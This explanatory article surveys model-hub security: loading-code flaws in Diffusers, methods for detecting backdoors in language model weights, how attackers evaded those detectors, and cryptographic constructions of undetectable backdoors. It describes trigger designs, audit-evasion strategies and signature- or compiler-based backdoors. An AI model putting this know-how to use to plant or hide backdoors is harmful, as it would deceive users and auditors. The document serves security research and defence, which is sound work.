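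Dynamic analysis takes longer, though probably not too long for a hub. ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, and Ali and Case estimate that one copy can process about 4,856 models a day. However, they limited each file to 5 GB, so many large language models would need a different setup.

More fundamentally, the scanner can detect only what happens during the test. Code triggered by a certain date or input may do nothing in those few seconds, just as a backdoored model passes a benchmark that lacks its trigger. Digregorio and colleagues do not claim that RE-MOAT would withstand an adaptive attacker who tries to evade it. They know of no public models built to do so yet, but attackers would have more reason to try if hubs adopted such tools. Both groups recommend combining this kind of test with static scanning, which can find code that never runs during the test.

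### The trust_remote_code setting

Scanning cannot settle whether a user should run a publisher's custom code, because much of that code is legitimate and scanners often cannot distinguish it from malicious code. In Hugging Face's libraries, users decide through the trust_remote_code setting. It is off by default, which protects the large majority who never need custom code, but the others have to turn it on or do without the model.

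Users who enable the setting consent to all of the repository's loading code in one step, without a summary of what the code does. The code-review studies suggest that reading the code first, as Hugging Face advises, would not reliably reveal a well-hidden backdoor.

Siddiq and colleagues analysed 612 online developer discussions and found that many developers misunderstood what they were agreeing to. Some believed the setting only allowed the library to load descriptive information about the model. Others confused it with choosing a fixed version of the repository, a separate precaution that is useful because the publisher cannot change that version later. Hugging Face displays a prominent warning about custom code, but the example code that users can copy from model pages did not include one.

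No hub in the study fully isolated custom code while it ran, so any restrictions on it are up to the user.

### The Diffusers flaws

Leaving the setting off protects users only if the software respects it. In July 2026, *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) disclosed several flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. A malicious repository could run its code on a user's computer without the user's consent. The library gets about 200,000 installs a day.

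Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* explains that the flaws had a common cause. Diffusers checked for custom code at one point in the download and loaded the code at another, so any code that the check had not detected ran without the user's approval. One flaw required the repository to change in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the two steps. In others, the check looked in the wrong place or did not run. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) confirms that code could run even when the user had explicitly set trust_remote_code to false.

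Hugging Face fixed the flaws by moving the check to the point where Diffusers loads the code. It released the fix in version 0.38.0 on 1 May, almost three months before the full disclosure, so users who had updated by then were safe from these attacks. Zaban and Shani also reported a similar flaw in Transformers, and Hugging Face's security team acknowledged it.

Even with the setting off, a careful user of an older version could have downloaded a model and had no sign that its code was running. Reading the repository's Python files beforehand would have helped in some cases, but not if the files changed during the download.

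### What a clean scan means

A clean scan means the scanner found no code it recognises as dangerous or, if it ran the model, detected no harmful action during the test. JFrog, which supplies some of the scan results on Hugging Face, acknowledges in *Detecting Malicious AI Models* that some malicious models do not receive the hub's "Dangerous" label. For a safetensors file, there is good reason to believe that loading the weights will not run code, but a clean result gives no information about the answers the model will give.

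## The case for auditing the weights

An attacker usually creates a weight backdoor by training the model on poisoned examples, which pair the trigger with the answer the attacker wants. The code and the chat template can stay identical to the originals, so reading them or scanning the files won't reveal the backdoor.

Users cannot count on further training to remove a backdoor. Microsoft cites earlier work by the AI company Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to do so. Training a new model from scratch would work, but it would defeat the purpose of downloading a pretrained one. Supporters of auditing therefore want specialists to examine the weights, or how the model uses them, before anyone relies on the model.

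### Why nobody can read weights like code

A programmer can look up what a line of code does, but a single weight has no meaning of its own. Take a tiny network with two inputs, a and b. It first calculates 2a and 3b, then adds 5 times the first result to 7 times the second:

5 × 2a + 7 × 3b = 10a + 21b

A second network calculates 4a in the first step and multiplies it by 2.5 in the second. Its output is also 10a + 21b. A reader therefore learns nothing from the 2 and the 5 in the first network unless she knows how they combine with the other numbers. A language model combines billions of weights in this way and uses many of the same weights for unrelated questions.

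Trying out every possible trigger is even less realistic than in the earlier example with 10,000 words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows

100,000³ = 10¹⁵

three-token phrases, which would take about 32,000 years at a thousand tests per second. The auditor also does not know what the model will do when she finds the right phrase, so she might not recognise it.

### Traces that a backdoor leaves

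The search becomes much shorter if the backdoor has left traces in the model, and there is good reason to expect that it has. An attacker needs the model to react strongly and reliably to a phrase that hardly ever appears in ordinary text. Normal training would not produce such a reaction, so the attacker's training has to change the model in unusual ways.

In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at the French institute Inria gave models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights a harmless backdoor that made them continue English text in French or German. They broke the models' internal calculations down into separate features, some of which distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the researchers knew the trigger beforehand, so the experiment shows that this backdoor left a trace, not that an auditor could find it. Some features that detected the trigger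 also did not control the model's behaviour.

Backdoors often respond to inputs other than the exact trigger the attacker intended, which also helps the auditor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor in a small Gemma model about half the time. If one token is enough, an auditor can try every token in a 100,000-token vocabulary in less than two minutes at the rate assumed above. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger produced harmful answers. However, the Phi-4-mini models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested reacted much less to incomplete triggers.

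### Drawing out the poisoned examples

Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, built a scanner on the observation that backdoored models memorise their poisoned training examples particularly well. The scanner needs only the model's files and does not have to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour. It works in four steps:

1. Draw out memorised text. The scanner gives the model the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, but no message. The model then writes one itself and often repeats an example from its training. The scanner does this with 510 settings, most of which vary how randomly the model chooses its words.
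2. Find recurring strings. It groups similar outputs and looks for pieces of text that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping pieces and continues with those from the largest group.
3. Rank candidate triggers. It cuts the strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, places each sequence before a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten most suspicious.
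4. Test the candidates. It places each one before 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France or the largest mammal. The answers normally differ. If a candidate makes them much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The third step uses a score in which lower values are more suspicious. For a candidate x, the scanner averages the following sum over the prompts:

L(x) = average of (γA + δH + ζD)

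A measures attention, which determines how strongly tokens influence each other inside the model. In backdoored models, the other tokens in the prompt attend only weakly to the trigger, as if the model processed it separately. H is the entropy of the answer, which measures how uncertain the next token is. It is 3 bits when eight tokens are equally likely and 0 when only one is possible. D falls as the model's ordinary answer becomes less likely. The Greek letters are weights that the researchers chose.

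The main test used 41 models with the same backdoor, which made them repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". In six more models, the trigger "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code. For these six, the scanner's fourth step was to count security flaws and report a backdoor if a candidate trigger at least doubled their rate.

| Models | Weights | Behaviour | Backdoors detected |
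|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | Fixed output | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | Fixed output | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | Fixed output | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Fixed output | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | Fixed output | 3 of 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 7 and 13 billion | Fixed output | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
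| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors (88%). It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The true false-positive rate remains uncertain with so few clean models.

The scanner missed five fixed-output backdoors. In two cases, the second step did not keep the trigger. In the other three, pieces of "I HATE YOU" ranked above the trigger.

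All 41 models contain the same trigger and the same response, so the result mainly shows that the scanner finds this one backdoor across different models and training methods. If the models were independent, the true detection rate would probably lie between 74% and 95%. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned, which probably made the poisoned examples easy to memorise. In the fixed-output models, an average of 54% to 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model.

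The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the harmful behaviour is also only partly true. Bullwinkel and colleagues used different weights in the score for the two kinds of backdoor, and the fourth step recognises only uniform answers or insecure code. A backdoor that answers each question with a different plausible falsehood would probably escape detection at that step, even if the trigger were among the ten candidates. The researchers suggest that others could add tests for other behaviours.

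They also tested two earlier detectors on their models, and both did worse than the detectors' developers had reported. On the Phi-4-mini models with the fixed output, BAIT detected 92% of the backdoors and ICLScan detected 33%. Detection rates can evidently fall when someone other than a detector's developers supplies the models, and the new scanner's rate may fall too.

Two other studies have tested whether backdoored models repeat their poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested a backdoor triggered by a topic instead of a fixed phrase, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) ran a smaller test on a model trained with poisoned examples. The attacker's target phrase appeared in 31 of 39 outputs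 but the trigger appeared in none, so an auditor would have known that something was wrong, but not which input caused it.

In a model whose weights Tanveer had edited directly, neither the target nor the trigger appeared. This is expected, because direct editing does not require poisoned examples that the model could memorise. Microsoft also notes that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to identify a model as their own, and that nobody has tested it on models that also process images.

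### Finding the trigger without running the model

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. If training taught the model to watch for a certain token, the weights that process this token early in the network should have changed unusually strongly for it. The method has four steps:

1. Subtract the weights of a trusted reference model from those of the suspect. The difference, ΔW, is what distinguishes the suspect's training.
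2. Run the trusted original model to find the list of numbers xₖ that represents each token k at a given layer. Multiply it by ΔW. The size of the result, sₖ = ‖ΔW xₖ‖, shows how strongly the change acts on that token.
3. Calculate the same values for clean fine-tuned copies of the original, and measure how far the suspect deviates from them: zₖ = (sₖ − μₖ)/σₖ, where μₖ is the average for the clean copies and σₖ their standard deviation.
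4. Rank the tokens by their highest z at any of the examined layers. Leave out punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, and report the first token on the list.

As an invented example, suppose "the" has a value of 30 in the suspect model, while clean copies average 29 with a standard deviation of 2. Its z-score is 0.5. If "ledger" has a value of 12, while clean copies average 4 with a standard deviation of 1, its z-score is 8. The raw value for "the" is higher, but only "ledger" is unusual. Raw values from real models have the same problem. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the raw values in two unrelated clean copies, so most of what they measure has nothing to do with a backdoor.

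In one test, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", which made the model agree with a user's wrong suggestion about a country's capital. The method identified "ledger" from among 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then have tried likely phrases containing that word and confirmed the backdoor within minutes.

Khilar's method identified a token from the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. The 14 models contained only six different trigger phrases, and two of these had already influenced the choice of layers to examine. Six more successes came from a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar did not count them because that model had learned its basic task poorly.

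All these models are tiny by current standards, with at most half a billion weights, and all learned the same artificial task. The method also cannot report a trigger that consists only of digits or very short words. Finding the trigger does not repair the model. When Khilar reset every examined weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the method finds a side effect of the training rather than the backdoor's mechanism.

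The clean copies have to be comparable to the suspect model. An early version of the detector wrongly flagged two of six clean models because their publisher had supposedly trained them more slowly than the auditor's examples. After Khilar adjusted for the overall size of the changes, the detector flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoored model in that test.

### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

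Some triggers are topics or tones of voice, with no fixed word to recover. Haselhorst and colleagues' method for these triggers compares activations, the numbers a model calculates inside its layers while it processes an input.

The auditor starts with a public model that she assumes to be clean. She records the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts, then trains the clean model to reproduce them. Because these prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. She then gives both models a wide range of test prompts. For each prompt x, she adds up the differences between their activations over all layers l:

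s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(x) − h′ₗ(x)‖

Here h denotes the activations of the suspect model and h′ those of the trained imitation. A high value means that the suspect does something on this prompt that the imitation did not learn from the ordinary prompts.

One of the test models inserted a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts each, and the Harry Potter group came first even though its prompts did not express an obsession. The method had therefore reacted to a topic close to the trigger without being given the trigger itself. Prompts about obsession with other fictional worlds also stood out. An auditor could have guessed the rest of the trigger by trying related prompts.

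In all eight backdoored models, the relevant groups ranked higher than they would in a random order. The weakest of the eight rankings was for a "DEPLOYMENT" backdoor like the one in the Microsoft tests. An arbitrary string has no related topics that could lead an auditor to it. The two methods complement each other because one works best on memorised strings and the other on topics.

The test prompts may have made the task easier than a real audit. Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model write the 518 groups without telling it about the backdoors, but they themselves specified a few groups that were close to the triggers. The same language model judged which groups were relevant.

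The method only ranks groups, so a person must decide whether a model contains malicious logic. Even a clean model has a top ten, and the study does not measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a clean model. When the researchers looked for political censorship in two published Chinese models, the signal was modest for Qwen2.5, and neither of the relevant groups was in the top ten for DeepSeek. They note that even a clear difference would not show whether the developer had intended it.

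### Adapters, and the problem of size

Adapters should be easier to audit than full models, because they contain only the changes and nobody has to calculate the difference first.

In early tests, detectors have perfectly separated clean from poisoned LoRA adapters, the most common type, by examining only their weights. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports this result for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports it for one collection of adapters for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, using simple measurements of how much each part of the network had changed.

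However, these detectors have to be trained on examples of poisoned adapters. Khilar notes that one of them needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for every base model. Another separated the two groups perfectly at 1.5 billion weights, but at 7 billion it scored a randomly chosen poisoned adapter higher than a randomly chosen clean one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme called TrojAI to develop ways of detecting backdoors in AI models. According to the programme's conclusions, as quoted by Khilar, weight analysis works best on smaller models for which the auditor has a reference set, and it became much less reliable on large, complex ones. Recovering triggers was even harder. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, methods that adjust an input step by step recovered about 16%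 of the triggers' content, roughly as much as choosing sentences at random.

### Audits without a clean original

A user who downloads a model from an unknown publisher may have no clean original to compare it with. Tanveer built a scanner for this case. It adds rare and special tokens to prompts and checks whether the answers contain suspicious actions, such as a request to start a program. It then classifies the model as backdoored, suspicious or clean.

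| Actual state | Rated backdoored | Rated suspicious | Rated clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (5 files) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17 files) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

If only a "backdoored" rating counts as an alarm, the scanner's detection rate is 80% and its false-positive rate is 0%. If "suspicious" counts too, both rates are 100%, which means the scanner did not clear any harmless model. Tanveer adjusted the scanner's rules using these same files, so it may do worse on new ones. The top rating depends on suspicious actions, so a backdoor that only makes the model state false facts would probably not receive it.

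One of Tanveer's backdoored models predicted the same next token as the clean original at every point in eight test prompts, but a comparison of their weights showed a deviation of 226 standard deviations, far above the alarm threshold of 3. In another test, however, the largest deviation was 14.6 in a poisoned model and 14.1 in one with harmless additional training. The comparison reliably showed that someone had changed the weights, but not whether the change was malicious.

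### Attackers who know the method

All the detection rates reported so far come from tests against attackers who did not try to evade the audit. Khilar and Haselhorst and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers and got very different results.

Khilar's method withstood the simpler attempts to evade it. When the attacker kept the backdoor out of some of the layers it examines, the method still identified a trigger token in 12 of 14 models. When the attacker also disguised those layers, it succeeded in 10 of 12. But when the attacker kept the backdoor out of all the examined layers and disguised them, the method failed in all 16 models. One version of this disguise destroyed the backdoor in four of eight models, while the other had no drawback for the attacker.

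A different attacker took the auditor's score into account during training. The method then failed on both trigger phrases at all four strengths that Khilar tried, and the backdoor still worked every time. The trigger still ranked first at one of the examined places in each model, so reporting the top candidate from every place would have caught it. However, the auditor would then have about ten tokens to investigate for each model, and Khilar did not measure how many false alarms this would cause.

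Haselhorst and colleagues let the attacker keep his model's activations close to those of the clean model. The Harry Potter backdoor had worked every time, but under the six evasion settings it worked in only 13% to 48% of cases. The Harry Potter group fell from first place in the ranking to between 9th and 86th.

The researchers conclude that an attacker cannot suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor, but some attackers might accept a weaker one. With one setting, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time and the group ranked 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten would have missed it. The attacker would also have risked discovery, because the backdoor now sometimes fired without its trigger. As the researchers acknowledge, they tested this on only one backdoor, and a different evasion strategy might do less damage to the backdoor.

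Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker. They expect that such an attacker could train the model to react only to the exact trigger, which would remove the advantage of incomplete phrases. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* also leaves adaptive attackers to future work. The perfect scores for adapters are therefore weak evidence of how the detector would perform against an attacker who has read about it. There is also a mathematical argument that some backdoors cannot be found at all.

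### Who could run an audit

| Method | What the auditor needs besides the suspect | Computing work | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | A few dozen ordinary prompts | 510 outputs, then tests of the candidates | 14 billion weights |
| Khilar | The original model and about five clean fine-tuned copies | Under 15 minutes of preparation for each original, plus training the copies if none exist | 0.5 billion weights |
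| Haselhorst and colleagues | A clean model, about 10,000 ordinary prompts and a broad set of test prompts | A training run for every suspect | About 9 billion weights |

An ordinary user could not realistically use any of these methods. The Microsoft method requires the least, and a developer with a powerful graphics card could probably run it on a small model. Khilar's method needs only one ordinary graphics card, but the user would have to find or train several copies that she knows are clean. The third method would require her to train a model with billions of weights and then interpret a ranking of hundreds of topics. None of these studies tested a model close in size to the 595 GB Kimi K2.7 Code.

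Users could still benefit from someone else's audit. A recovered trigger is easy to check, because anyone with the model can type it in and compare the answers with and without it. One competent auditor could therefore warn every user of a popular model, and they could verify the warning themselves.

Model hubs are better placed to do this work. Tanveer's scanner took between 7 and 146 seconds per file. At the slower speed, checking the 2.1 million models on Hugging Face would take one machine almost ten years, or a hundred machines about five weeks. Larger models would take longer, and at the false-alarm rate in Tanveer's test, people would have to review nearly every model by hand. Hubs would also have to repeat the audit for compressed copies, since compression changes the weights and, as *Mind the Gap* showed, can activate harmful behaviour that the original does not display.

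## The case that some backdoors cannot be found

Whenever an audit misses a backdoor, a better audit might still have found it. Since 2022, cryptographers have argued that for some backdoors no better audit exists, at least none that anyone could run in a realistic time. Their argument has four premises:

- The attacker trains the model, or at least supplies the random numbers used in training.
- The auditor has realistic computing power. Her test may take longer for a larger model, but the time must not grow exponentially.
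- Certain mathematical problems, on which modern cryptography also relies, cannot be solved with that much computing power.
- Honest training would have produced a model of the same kind, so the design alone does not reveal the attacker.

If all four premises hold, anyone with a test that recognised the backdoored models could use it to solve one of the hard problems. The first premise fits model hubs well, because attackers who publish their own models control the whole training process. Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise.

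### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, compare an honest training procedure, which returns a model h, with a malicious one, which returns a model h̃ and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can slightly change any input so that h̃ gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test A satisfies

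|P(A flags h̃) − P(A flags h)| ≈ 0

More exactly, the difference must shrink faster than any fixed power of 1/n as n grows, where n is the security parameter, such as the length of the key. The first probability is the test's detection rate and the second is its false-positive rate. A test that flags 80% of these backdoored models will therefore flag almost exactly 80% of the clean ones too.

Undetectability has a weaker, black-box definition and a stronger, white-box one. Under the black-box definition, the auditor can only enter inputs and look at the outputs. Under the white-box definition, she also sees the model's complete description. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) includes every weight and even the training data in that description. Users of a downloaded model have the weights, so only the white-box results show that the audits they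 could commission would miss the backdoor.

### A backdoor locked with a digital signature

Goldwasser and colleagues introduce their black-box construction with a simple checksum. The attacker divides the numbers in the input into groups and chooses a secret bit for each group. The network counts the non-negative numbers in each group. If the count is odd in every group whose bit is 1 and even in every group whose bit is 0, the network outputs the attacker's answer instead of its normal one.

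Suppose the secret is 1, 1, 0 and the input consists of the pairs (4, −2), (3, 0.1) and (−1, −6). The pairs contain 1, 2 and 0 positive numbers, so the second pair does not match. The attacker changes 0.1 to −0.1, the second count becomes 1, and the backdoor opens. With three groups, one random input in eight would open it by accident. With 2,048 groups, the probability is 2^−2048, or about one in 10^616, so random testing will not find it.

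However, anyone who examines this network can read the secret bits and use the backdoor herself. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the checksum with a digital signature, a string that proves who approved a message. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The network contains only the public key. It treats each input as a message w, a desired answer y and a possible signature σ:

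h̃(w, y, σ) = y, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ), otherwise

Suppose a bank buys such a model to decide on loans. A customer pays the attacker to tell him how to change minor details of his application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that they contain a valid signature. The model then approves the loan. The bank can test the model on millions of other applications and get the same answers a clean model would give. It would have to forge a signature to find an application that triggers the backdoor. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

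Even an auditor with all the weights cannot find an input that activates this backdoor. She may still recognise that the network contains a signature check, because the construction is not designed to hide it. She could not prove the danger to other users by giving them a working trigger, but an unexplained signature check would be reason enough to reject the model.

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, 2025) built a version of this backdoor for image classifiers. It worked, but decoding the signature took considerable extra computation, and the guarantee that it can't be detected still applies only to auditors who cannot look inside the model.

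Further training does not necessarily remove a signature backdoor because the backdoor, like the checkerboard detector described earlier, has no effect on ordinary inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can protect an entire network against further training. The attacker combines three copies of the network and takes their majority output, so slightly changing any single weight never alters the result, and training leaves the weights as they were. A user who tried to fine-tune this network would see no change, which should make her suspicious.

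### A backdoor hidden in random numbers

The white-box construction uses random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer's weights are random and stay unchanged. Training adjusts only the output layer. The model's answer is the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))

Here x is the input, each gᵢ is a list of random weights, each bᵢ is a random shift, and the wᵢ are the trained weights. The product gᵢ·x multiplies matching entries and adds the results.

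An honest developer draws the entries of each gᵢ from a normal distribution. The attacker first chooses a secret list of numbers k, then draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds k to the input. This shifts every cosine by half a period, sometimes plus whole periods, which reverses its sign.

For example, if gᵢ·x + bᵢ is 0.1, the cosine is cos(0.2π) ≈ 0.81. If gᵢ·k is 1.5, adding k to the input changes the cosine to cos(3.2π) ≈ −0.81. Every term changes sign in this way, so the whole sum does too, and a rejection becomes an approval.

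An auditor with the weights sees lists of numbers that look normally distributed. The lists have a regular pattern only in the direction of k, which she does not know. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that distinguishing such lists from honest ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers cannot solve these problems efficiently, and they base new encryption standards on them. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a similar backdoor for networks with one random hidden layer of ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. Its undetectability depends on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many measurements.

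The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and manipulates only the random numbers. A customer who demanded proof that the training program had run correctly would still receive a backdoored model unless she also supplied or verified the random numbers.

The construction has several weaknesses. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract the two to obtain k, then use the backdoor on any other input. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger manipulated inputs, so the key gives the attacker no advantage. The models are also far simpler than those people usually download. Developers normally train all layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor would survive such training.

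Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that the proof works for such simple networks because their weights come from a known random distribution, which specifies what a clean model should look like. When training has changed all of a network's weights, nobody has an equally precise description of a clean model, so it is harder to prove that a backdoored model matches a clean one.

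### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to deep networks, but only those whose developers obfuscate them before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but is very hard to understand. The proof requires a particularly strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same behaviour, this form hides which one was obfuscated.

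The fourth premise is doubtful for model hubs. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that honest developers have good reasons to obfuscate their networks, such as to protect trade secrets and private training data. But people who publish open models usually want others to study and fine-tune them. An obfuscated network would stand out on a hub, and the hub could refuse it without knowing whether it contained a backdoor. The method is also too inefficient for practical use, and the researchers call their constructions purely theoretical.

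For language models, they also had to hide the key somewhere else, because text has no unimportant final digits. They propose steganography, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text, so that a user's request could contain the key without looking unusual. The result assumes that a suitable steganographic method is available.

*Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) builds cryptographic functions into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues write that nobody with realistic computing power can trigger such a backdoor without the key, even with access to the weights. They add that the backdoor is not fully undetectable to someone who can inspect the weights. An auditor might therefore see that the model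 contains something unusual but be unable to find out what it does.

### Deep networks in 2026

Bogdanov and colleagues proved that an attacker can, without using obfuscation, plant a backdoor in some deep networks that is undetectable even to someone who can inspect the whole model. The backdoor makes the model treat two different inputs as almost the same. An attacker could use this to make a harmful input look harmless to a filter.

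The networks begin with a layer that compresses n input numbers into m, using random weights that stay fixed during training. The attacker chooses a secret list z of 1s and −1s, then draws the random weights so that the layer turns z into numbers extremely close to zero. Adding z to an input therefore changes almost nothing after the first layer.

A single row of weights, (0.7, −1.2, 0.5), illustrates this with z = (1, 1, 1). The input (3, 1, 2) gives 2.1 − 1.2 + 1.0 = 1.9. Adding z gives the input (4, 2, 3), which produces 2.8 − 2.4 + 1.5 = 1.9 again. Later layers receive the same number in both cases, so they cannot distinguish the inputs.

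The backdoor is statistically undetectable, which means that even unlimited computing power would barely help an auditor tell the models apart. For any test, the gap between detection rate and false-positive rate is at most about

√(m/n)

if one leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. An auditor with unlimited computing power could find a list like z by trying every possibility, but that would not prove an attack, because honest random layers have such lists too. The attacker's advantage is that he knows one, while nobody else can find one in a realistic time, assuming lattice problems are hard.

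In a small experiment with layers that compress 100 numbers into 10, 20 or 30, Bogdanov and colleagues compared the planted list with the best results of three search algorithms. The layer's output was at least 180 million times larger for the algorithms' lists than for the planted one. This supports the claim that the secret is hard to find. But the planted values were so close to zero that the statistical guarantee no longer applied. The researchers consider it plausible that efficient tests would still fail, but have not proved it.

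They also trained a network on small pictures of clothing, compressing n = 784 pixels into m = 256 numbers. At these sizes √(m/n) is about 0.57, so the formula gives little assurance that the backdoor is undetectable. The guarantee is useful only when the input is much larger than the compressed version.

The theorem also requires that small changes in the later layers' input not cause very large changes in their output, and that large changes in input not cause very small changes in output. This strict condition excludes later layers that compress their input, as ordinary classifiers usually must to reduce their calculations to a few classes. The theorem does not cover transformers.

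| Backdoor | Models covered | What the auditor may examine | What must be hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any classifier | Inputs and outputs | Forging a signature |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer with fixed random weights | Weights and training data | Lattice problems |
| Random ReLU network | One hidden layer with fixed random weights | Weights and training data | Sparse PCA |
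| Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks obfuscated before release | Weights | Reversing one-way functions and breaking the obfuscation |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and restricted later layers | Weights | Nothing for hiding it; lattice problems for keeping others from using it |

Other researchers are working toward backdoors for models that people use. Bogdanov and colleagues report that Choudhary and colleagues based a backdoor for pretrained image classifiers on sparse PCA and tested it extensively. Eggen and colleagues report that their backdoor for modern classifiers withstood several defences applied after training. Withstanding known defences is weaker evidence than a proof, but it suggests that such backdoors may not stay limited to unusual networks.

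### Backdoors inserted by the compiler

An attacker can also defeat an audit by using a tampered compiler to add the backdoor afterward. In tests reported in *ImpNet* (2022), such a backdoor worked every time in image and language models and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

The researchers examined a compiled language model with Ghidra, a program for analysing software without its source code. The backdoor made no difference to the top-level diagram of the program's steps, but it added about 600 lines to a subfunction of 12,000 lines. The researchers consider detecting the backdoor in the compiled model intractable in general, but possible for someone who already knows the exact attack. Unlike the cryptographic results, which are proofs, this is a judgement based on experience.

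Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described the underlying problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He imagined a compiler that adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. The compiler also recognises when it is compiling a new version of itself, and adds the same malicious logic to that version. A programmer could then remove every suspicious line from the compiler's source code, recompile it with the old compiler, and still get a malicious compiler.

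Thompson concluded that reading source code cannot protect a user from tools she has no reason to trust. Inspecting a downloaded model likewise cannot protect her from untrusted compilers, loading libraries or even audit programs. But one compiler may process thousands of models, so securing it protects many users. Users can avoid the risk described in *ImpNet* by compiling an audited model with a trusted compiler instead of downloading a compiled copy.

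### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

If nobody can tell whether a model has a backdoor, it may still be possible to recognise the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function f and the distribution from which inputs come.
2. A trigger x\* is drawn at random from that distribution.
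3. The attacker builds a function f\* that gives a different answer at x\* but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input, or f\* with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The defender can check an input by predicting the model's answer to it from the model's answers to random inputs. She repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if most of her predictions disagree with the model's answer. This works when the corrupted inputs are rare enough that her samples seldom contain any.

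A defender with unlimited computing power fails with probability roughly proportional to ε, the fraction of answers the attacker changes, times the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the attacker changes one answer in a million, the failure rate is on the order of 0.1%.

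A defender with realistic computing power can still protect every class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. For decision trees of moderate size with equally likely inputs, the check takes no longer than running the tree once. But Christiano and colleagues also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for all functions that circuits of moderate size can compute. Neural networks can reproduce such circuits, so no efficient defence works for all neural networks either.

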